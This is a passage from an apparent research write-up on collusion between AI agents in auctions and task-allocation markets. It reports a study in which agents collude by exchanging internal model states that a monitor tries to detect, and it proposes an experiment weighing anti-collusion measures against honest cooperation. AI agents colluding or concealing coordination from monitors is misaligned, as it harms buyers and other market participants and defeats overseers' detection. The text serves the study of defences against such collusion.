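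This approach works better for teams than for markets. Contractors form a bidding ring because high prices are profitable, not because they can't follow the rules. The closest equivalent in a market is the buyer's limit of 75, which reduces what contractors can gain from collusion.

### A missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured detection, false alarms and useful cooperation in the same task-allocation market. The closest studies each cover only some of these. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) simulates an auction in which agents can collude by exchanging internal model states instead of text. Its detector had an average AUROC of 0.993 when the agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. Collusion cut the seller's revenue by about 11 to 12 credits with three of the four models and had almost no effect with the fourth. These results cover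 detection and damage, but not useful coordination among honest agents.

Yang and colleagues come closer to a joint measure. They add the share of buyers who are misled in their choice to the share of sales that honest sellers lose through mistaken complaints, so a penalty that protects buyers by driving out honest sellers scores badly. But their study concerns false product listings, not collusion, and its sellers have no work to share. Choudhury and colleagues measure both helpful cooperation and harm to outsiders, but in shared code bases without bidding.

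A joint experiment could put the same agents in a market where they both bid for tasks and exchange favours. It would need independent bidders, honest groups that exchange favours, rings, and rings that also exchange favours. Researchers could record the alarm rate, the price relative to cost, and the number of worthwhile favours completed, with and without each anti-collusion measure. The honest groups matter most because their results would show how much cooperation a measure destroys.

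Building such a market may be difficult. Cahyono tried to extend his study to a pricing game and a double auction, but neither gave a usable test. New agents did not start out competing, so he could not tell whether high prices were collusion that had persisted or what the agents did by default.
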